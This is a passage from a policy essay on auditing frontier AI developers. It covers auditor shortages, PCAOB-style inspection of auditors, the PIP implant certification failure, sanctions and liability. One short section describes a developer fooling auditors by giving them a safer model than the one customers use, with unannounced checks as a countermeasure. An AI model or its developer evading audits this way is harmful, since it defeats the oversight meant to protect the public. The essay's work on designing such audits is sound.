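| AI-assisted auditing | Numbers | Auditors can check more evidence, but may all miss the same faults |

Phasing in the audit requirement is the safest choice for deployers. If a law covered 2,500 of the 10,000 companies in its first year and added 2,500 more each year, it would need about 340 auditors at the start instead of 1,360. The most dangerous uses should come first. A legislature could also delay each phase until enough auditors had qualified, but companies that wanted to avoid audits would then have a reason to hire auditors away. A final date that applied no matter how many auditors had qualified would limit this.

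Provisional licenses let people work before they fully qualify. In CMMC's version, more than 2,000 certified professionals can assist on assessments while a certified assessor makes the final decisions. This is a good way to train people, but it moves the shortage to the experienced auditors who have to supervise them.

The Cyber AB has proposed relaxing the requirements. It would reduce the minimum assessment team from three certified assessors to two, one of whom would only check quality. The same staff could then form 50% more teams, but the assessor doing the assessment would have no certified colleague working alongside them to notice mistakes. The Cyber AB would also replace a federal background investigation, which takes several months, with a commercial one. This seems a better way to save time because it does not lower the technical standard. However, the stricter investigation may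 be worth the wait for auditors who will see how a frontier model could help build a weapon.

The Cyber AB also proposes letting assessors examine only what changed when a certified contractor makes a significant change to its network. This would save work without lowering the standard for auditors. Such a change currently requires a complete new assessment, which can discourage contractors from improving their security. If the second frontier audit each year covered only changes and took half as much work, the number of auditors needed would fall from 26 to about 20. But the auditor would have to check for changes that the developer had not reported.

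Consortia make better use of rare specialists, since one virologist could work on audits of several developers. But if that virologist underestimates a danger, the same mistake may appear in all of those audits. A second specialist should therefore review the most important conclusions, even though this uses up some of the time saved.

Public auditors are most practical where the number of audits is small. The Pentagon already uses its own staff to assess contractors with the most sensitive information. The Cyber AB says a government audit service for the whole defense industry would be infeasible. It has an interest in that conclusion, but the numbers support it. Employing 26 frontier auditors would be a much smaller undertaking, provided the government could pay them enough to stay.

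Funding for training takes longer to help. Obernolte and Trahan's draft includes AI scholarships and fellowships, community college centers and measures to attract experts. A student who began a four-year degree when the law took effect would miss the first eight audits of each large developer, and much of what the student learned in the first year about testing models would be out of date by graduation. Paid placements with working audit teams would produce useful auditors sooner, especially if the teams took people who already knew biology or computer security.

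AI could reduce routine work. Suppose reviewing records takes 60% of the time in a deployer audit and 20% in a frontier audit, and AI halves that time. The number of auditors needed would fall from about 1,360 to 955 for deployers, but only from 26 to about 24 for frontier developers. AI may soon do much more of the technical testing too, although the automated auditors described earlier missed many planted faults. According to The Cyber AB, the 2026 edition of ISO/IEC 17020, an international standard for inspection, covers the use of AI but still leaves the final judgment to a person.

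The choice of AI tool also matters. An auditor who used Claude to search Anthropic's records would be relying on the audited company's own product to find its faults. But Anthropic might refuse to let a competitor's model read the records. An open-weight model running on the auditor's own computers would avoid both problems, but would probably be some months behind the best closed models.

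## Checking the auditors and acting when they fail

Somebody has to check auditors' work after they receive a license, whatever tools they use. A proficiency test can show what a team can do, but not how it will behave two years later when it has a tight deadline and wants to keep its client. An oversight body checks this by selecting finished audits, repeating part of the work and comparing the results. It can then publish the faults it finds, order the auditor to correct them, and suspend or withdraw the license if the auditor does not.

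### The board that inspects accountants

The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding large debts from investors. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million for auditing Enron and another $27 million for consulting and other services. At the time, large American accounting firms reviewed each other's work, and Deloitte gave Andersen a favorable review within weeks of the bankruptcy. In 2002, Congress replaced this self-regulation with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises.

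The board inspects firms that regularly audit more than 100 public companies every year, and most others at least once every three years. The PCAOB's description of its 2026 procedures sets out these steps:

1. Inspectors choose which audits to examine, and which parts of them, using both risk and random selection. The firm has no influence over the choice.
2. They read the auditor's working papers and interview the audit team.
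3. If they suspect a fault, they discuss it with the firm. If they still suspect it afterward, they describe it in a written comment form, and the firm can reply.
4. The board publishes a report. Part I.A lists audits in which the firm did not have enough evidence for its opinion, and other parts cover lesser breaches and problems with independence.
5. Criticisms of the firm's general quality controls stay secret for 12 months, and permanently if the firm fixes the problems in that time.
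6. Inspectors can refer serious matters to the board's enforcement staff, the SEC or other authorities.

The temporary secrecy gives firms a reason to improve. On September 1, the PCAOB (2026) published hidden parts of two earlier reports because the firms had not fixed the problems to its satisfaction.

An AI oversight body could copy most of this procedure, but it would need better access. PCAOB inspectors see only what the auditor kept and what the audited company has made public. An inspector of AI audits who read a record of one failed hacking attempt could not tell whether the model would have succeeded with better instructions. To find out, the inspector would have to rerun the test on the same version of the model, so the law should require developers to preserve every version that an auditor has examined.

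The procedure is also slow for AI. The board published its 2025 inspection reports on the six largest firms in August 2026, and criticisms of their quality controls can stay secret until the summer of 2027. On that schedule, if AI inspectors found in mid-2025 that an auditor's testing method no longer worked, other auditors might keep using it for two years. An AI oversight body should therefore warn all auditors about a faulty method within days, even if it waits to name the firm.

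### What the inspection results show

The usual measure of an accounting firm's performance is its deficiency rate, the share of inspected audits that appear in Part I.A. The figures for individual firms come from *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026). The totals come from a March 2025 PCAOB release and *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026).

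| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| All inspected firms | 46% | 39% | 23% |

The first four firms, known as the Big Four, audit companies that make up about 80% of the US stock market's value. Their combined rate rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025), and then fell to 8% in 2025.

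A deficiency means the auditor lacked enough evidence to approve the company's accounts, which may still have been correct. Similarly, an AI audit would be deficient if the auditor approved a model after one failed hacking attempt, even if the model was safe. Deficiency rates also do not describe the average audit, because inspectors deliberately choose many of the riskier ones.

The rates also depend on how strict the inspectors are. George Kramer, who worked as a lawyer at the board for 12 years, questions the latest figures in *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Kramer calculates that chance alone would produce the Big Four's improvement in 2025 about once in 14,000 times. If earlier trends had continued, their rate would have been 14% to 17%. Kramer suspects that the board or, less likely, the SEC removed findings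 after the firms complained. The board dated the four reports over nine weeks, but had dated the previous year's on a single day. Kramer accepts that his suspicion is speculative, because the law keeps firms' challenges to findings confidential.

Other evidence suggests that at least some of the improvement is real. The board's acting chair had already reported better preliminary results in 2025, before the new leadership arrived in February 2026. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Rates also fell at smaller American firms, although more lenient inspections could explain that too. Outside the United States, the rate for members of the global accounting networks rose from 24% to 26%. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that a survey of regulators in many countries also found slightly more problems than the year before.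 The board's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, says it is still trying to identify the causes.

A separate team could answer much of the question by reinspecting a random sample of audits from 2024 and 2025 under the same criteria. The board could also publish how many findings it dropped between the draft and final reports, without naming the firms' clients.

Deficiency rates would be even harder to interpret for frontier AI. In the earlier example of six developers with two audits each, an oversight body could inspect all 12 audits every year. If two were deficient, the rate would be 17%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 2% to 48%. Descriptions of the individual faults would be more useful than the rate.

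### A watchdog that politicians can weaken

In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that provision. As Kramer recounts, the SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members, cut its budget and required it to reduce its staff. The SEC could do this because it appoints the members, approves the budget and, since a 2010 Supreme Court decision, can dismiss members without showing misconduct. The new chairman, Logothetis, is a retired EY auditor, according to JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*.

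Enforcement slowed during the change of chair. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026) counts 28 completed cases about audits in 2025 before the previous chair left in July, and five in the rest of the year. Those five accounted for less than 2% of the year's $17.6 million in penalties for such cases. Some of the difference may be because the departing chair hurried to finish cases.

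The board is still working. Its inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they examined in 2025 (Bloomberg Tax, *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says*, 2026). In August 2026, it planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*, 2026), but by November it had created five specialist enforcement units (Prickett, *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*, 2026). Logothetis also wants inspectors to use firms' own assessments to identify risky audits, which might let them inspect more audits (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program*, 2026). But a firm that helps identify risky audits could steer inspectors away from its worst work, so the board should keep selecting some audits at random.

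### An auditor of auditors for AI

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a similar nonprofit for AI. It would set standards for auditors, inspect their work, fine them and revoke their accreditation. Government would give final approval to its standards. As a private body, it could pay its staff more than a government agency could. To check an audit, it could have a second auditor repeat the work with the same access as the first. Brundage and colleagues also want outsiders to fund published assessments of auditors, which would cover, among other things, whether different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence.

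The proposal has separate protections against capture by industry and by government. Many board members would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries. The body would have several sources of funding and public rules on conflicts of interest. More than one government could appoint and remove board members, so no single government would control it.

The PCAOB's recent history supports the concern about government control. Compulsory fees on public companies and brokers fund the board, but the SEC still cut the board's budget. An AI oversight body would need a minimum budget written into law as well as a secure source of money. International appointments would be harder to arrange, because members chosen by foreign governments would probably face a constitutional challenge if they tried to punish auditors under American law. It might be more practical for several national bodies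 to inspect the same audit separately and publish any disagreement.

Congress is considering more direct government supervision of auditors. Under the FRONTIER Act, which House members introduced in July 2026 as the successor to the draft Great American AI Act, licensed auditors would report to federal overseers, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Officials would get information quickly, but they would still need the skill to recognize a poor audit.

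### What a certifier missed at PIP

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants with certification from TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection company that had been its notified body since 1997. TÜV Rheinland's job was to assess PIP's quality system and the design file for the implants. The file specified an approved medical-grade silicone, but for years PIP filled many implants with a cheaper industrial silicone. About 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants.

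TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, which gave employees time to hide the evidence. It never examined PIP's business records or had the implants tested. Comparing the amount of approved silicone PIP bought with the number of implants it sold would probably have exposed the fraud. French regulators discovered it during an inspection in March 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later received a four-year prison sentence.

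Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. In 2017, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not comply. The court left it to national law to decide when patients could claim damages. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected Schmitt's claim because TÜV Rheinland had received no such evidence. In another PIP case in 2020, however, the German court accepted that a notified body could in principle be liable to patients.

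French courts also disagreed with each other. A court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, and an appeals court reversed the decision in 2015. France's highest civil court overturned that reversal in 2018, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. By then, many of the women had waited more than ten years for an answer.

The EU has since closed part of the gap. Its 2017 regulation on medical devices requires notified bodies to visit manufacturers without warning at least once every five years and to test samples of their products.

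An AI developer could commit a similar fraud by giving auditors a safer version of a model than the one its customers use. Auditors could check for this by sending the same requests to the public version through ordinary customer accounts at unannounced times. A law should explicitly require such checks, because auditors may otherwise argue, as TÜV Rheinland did, that nobody required them to look for fraud.

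### Four warning signs

An oversight body can look for signs of trouble before a scandal occurs, although each may have an innocent explanation.

An auditor that reports almost no serious faults may be missing some. If one developer in ten has a serious fault, 40 thorough audits would all find none only about 1.5% of the time (0.9⁴⁰). But developers may be repairing faults before the auditor writes the final report, so the oversight body can compare drafts with final reports and look for evidence of repairs. If the drafts also reported no faults, a second team should repeat a random sample of the tests, as the researchers in Gujarat arranged. The oversight body may miss faults too. New York City's staff found one fault in a set of hiring-software audits, and the state comptroller's staff found at least 17 in the same set.

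It would be suspicious if, say, 60% of developers changed auditors after an adverse report and only 10% did so after a clean one. A developer may have a good reason to switch, such as a rotation rule or the need for a specialist the old auditor lacks. When an American public company changes its accounting auditor, it must disclose any recent disagreements with the old one, and the departing auditor must state whether it agrees with the company's account. An AI oversight body could require the same statements, then check whether the new auditor followed up on the old one's unresolved findings.

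**Very short audits.** A two-day audit may be reasonable if it covers only a small change or if software does most of the testing. Inspectors can compare the time spent with the work the report describes. If an auditor claims to have needed only two days for the kind of evaluation that takes METR a week or more, inspectors should ask for the computer records of every run.

**Incidents soon after certification.** If 100 certified models each have a 2% chance of a serious incident in any month, about two will have one in the first month, even if every auditor did a good job. Attackers may also have invented a new method since the audit. To check whether this happened, inspectors can test the preserved version of the model using only methods available on the audit date. If they find the fault, the auditor probably should have found it too. If only the new method reveals it, the audit criteria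 need updating, and other developers' certificates may need another review.

### Choosing a sanction

The right response depends on whether an auditor was outdated, careless or dishonest:

| Sanction | Most useful against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public report | Poor work by firms that value their reputation | Some developers may prefer a lenient auditor |
| Order to correct | Honest mistakes and outdated methods | Inspectors have to return to check |
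| Fine | Deliberate shortcuts | Large firms can absorb it, and small ones may be unable to pay |
| Civil liability | Carelessness that injures people | Cases are slow, and the risk may drive good auditors away |
| Suspension or loss of license | Fraud and repeated failure | Clients may have nobody else to hire |

Withdrawing a license is the most powerful sanction but the hardest to use in a small market. Arthur Andersen stopped auditing public companies in 2002 after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had collapsed and only four large accounting firms remained. If only two AI auditors can assess biological risks, removing one gives the other a monopoly, and regulators may tolerate bad work to avoid that.

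A partial suspension makes the threat more believable. After the German payments company Wirecard collapsed with €1.9 billion missing, Germany's audit regulator fined Wirecard's auditor, EY, €500,000 in 2023. It also barred EY from taking on new audits of listed companies and other businesses of public interest for two years, but let it keep its existing clients. An AI oversight body could similarly stop an auditor from taking new clients, withdraw its approval for one specialty, or ban the people responsible.

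Civil liability would let injured people recover money from a careless auditor, but unlimited liability could leave the most dangerous models without an auditor. If an auditor earns $2 million from an audit and has a 1% chance of missing a fault that causes $1 billion of harm, its expected liability is $10 million, five times its fee. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors would rationally refuse such work. They suggest limited legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practices. That protection should not result in neither the developer nor the auditor being liable.

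Opinion on such protection was already divided in 2023, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, collected public comments. According to NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards*, a number of commenters wanted to protect researchers and perhaps some auditors, while some doubted that AI companies should receive similar protection. NTIA thought a healthy market for independent evaluation might depend on auditors facing some liability. Capping auditors' damages for honest mistakes, but not for knowingly approving false claims, would address both concerns.

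### Whether a certificate should protect the developer

A certificate could have no effect in court, count as evidence of care, create a presumption that the developer was careful, or give complete immunity. Stronger protection encourages developers to seek audits, but it also makes a lenient auditor more valuable to them. If a developer expects to pay $50 million in damages and a certificate would halve that, the certificate is worth $25 million to the developer even if the audit was poor.

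If the law protects both the developer and the auditor, victims could be left with very little. Suppose that a model causes $100 million of harm, the developer avoids liability because the model was certified, and the law limits the auditor's liability to $5 million. The victims would bear the other $95 million. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people.

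Brundage and colleagues think the case for a legal shield is strongest when a user deliberately misuses a model in a way that even the best safeguards could not have prevented. They think granting a broad shield in return for a shallow audit is worse than granting none. In most cases, it is better to treat the certificate as evidence. A court can then give more weight to a thorough, recent audit than to a superficial one, and ask whether the audit covered the danger that caused the harm. Early versions of California's SB 813 would have given developers stronger protection, but that protection never became law. A developer that hid important information from its auditor should get no benefit from the certificate.

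### When an auditor loses its license

When an auditor loses its license, some of its existing certificates may still be right, but nobody can be sure which ones. The SEC faced this problem in May 2024, when it permanently barred the accounting firm BF Borgers from auditing public companies. The SEC had found that the firm's failure to follow auditing standards affected more than 1,500 filings. The firm's clients needed a new auditor for future filings. The SEC's staff did not require them to amend every old filing, but each client had to consider whether its own needed correcting.

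AI regulators should not leave that decision to developers, because a faulty certificate may cover a model that is already dangerous. Canceling every certificate at once would also be harmful. If a disqualified auditor had issued 40 certificates and the remaining auditors could review five a month, the last developer would wait eight months for a review.

The reason an auditor was disqualified can help the oversight body decide which certificates to review first. If one biologist falsified results, the body could immediately suspend the certificates that relied on that person's work and leave the others in force until a new auditor has reviewed them. If the whole firm sold favorable reports, the body should treat every certificate as unproven, review the most dangerous models first, and prevent developers from adding users or capabilities in the meantime. In either case, the new auditors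 will work faster if the law requires the old one to hand over its working papers and test records.
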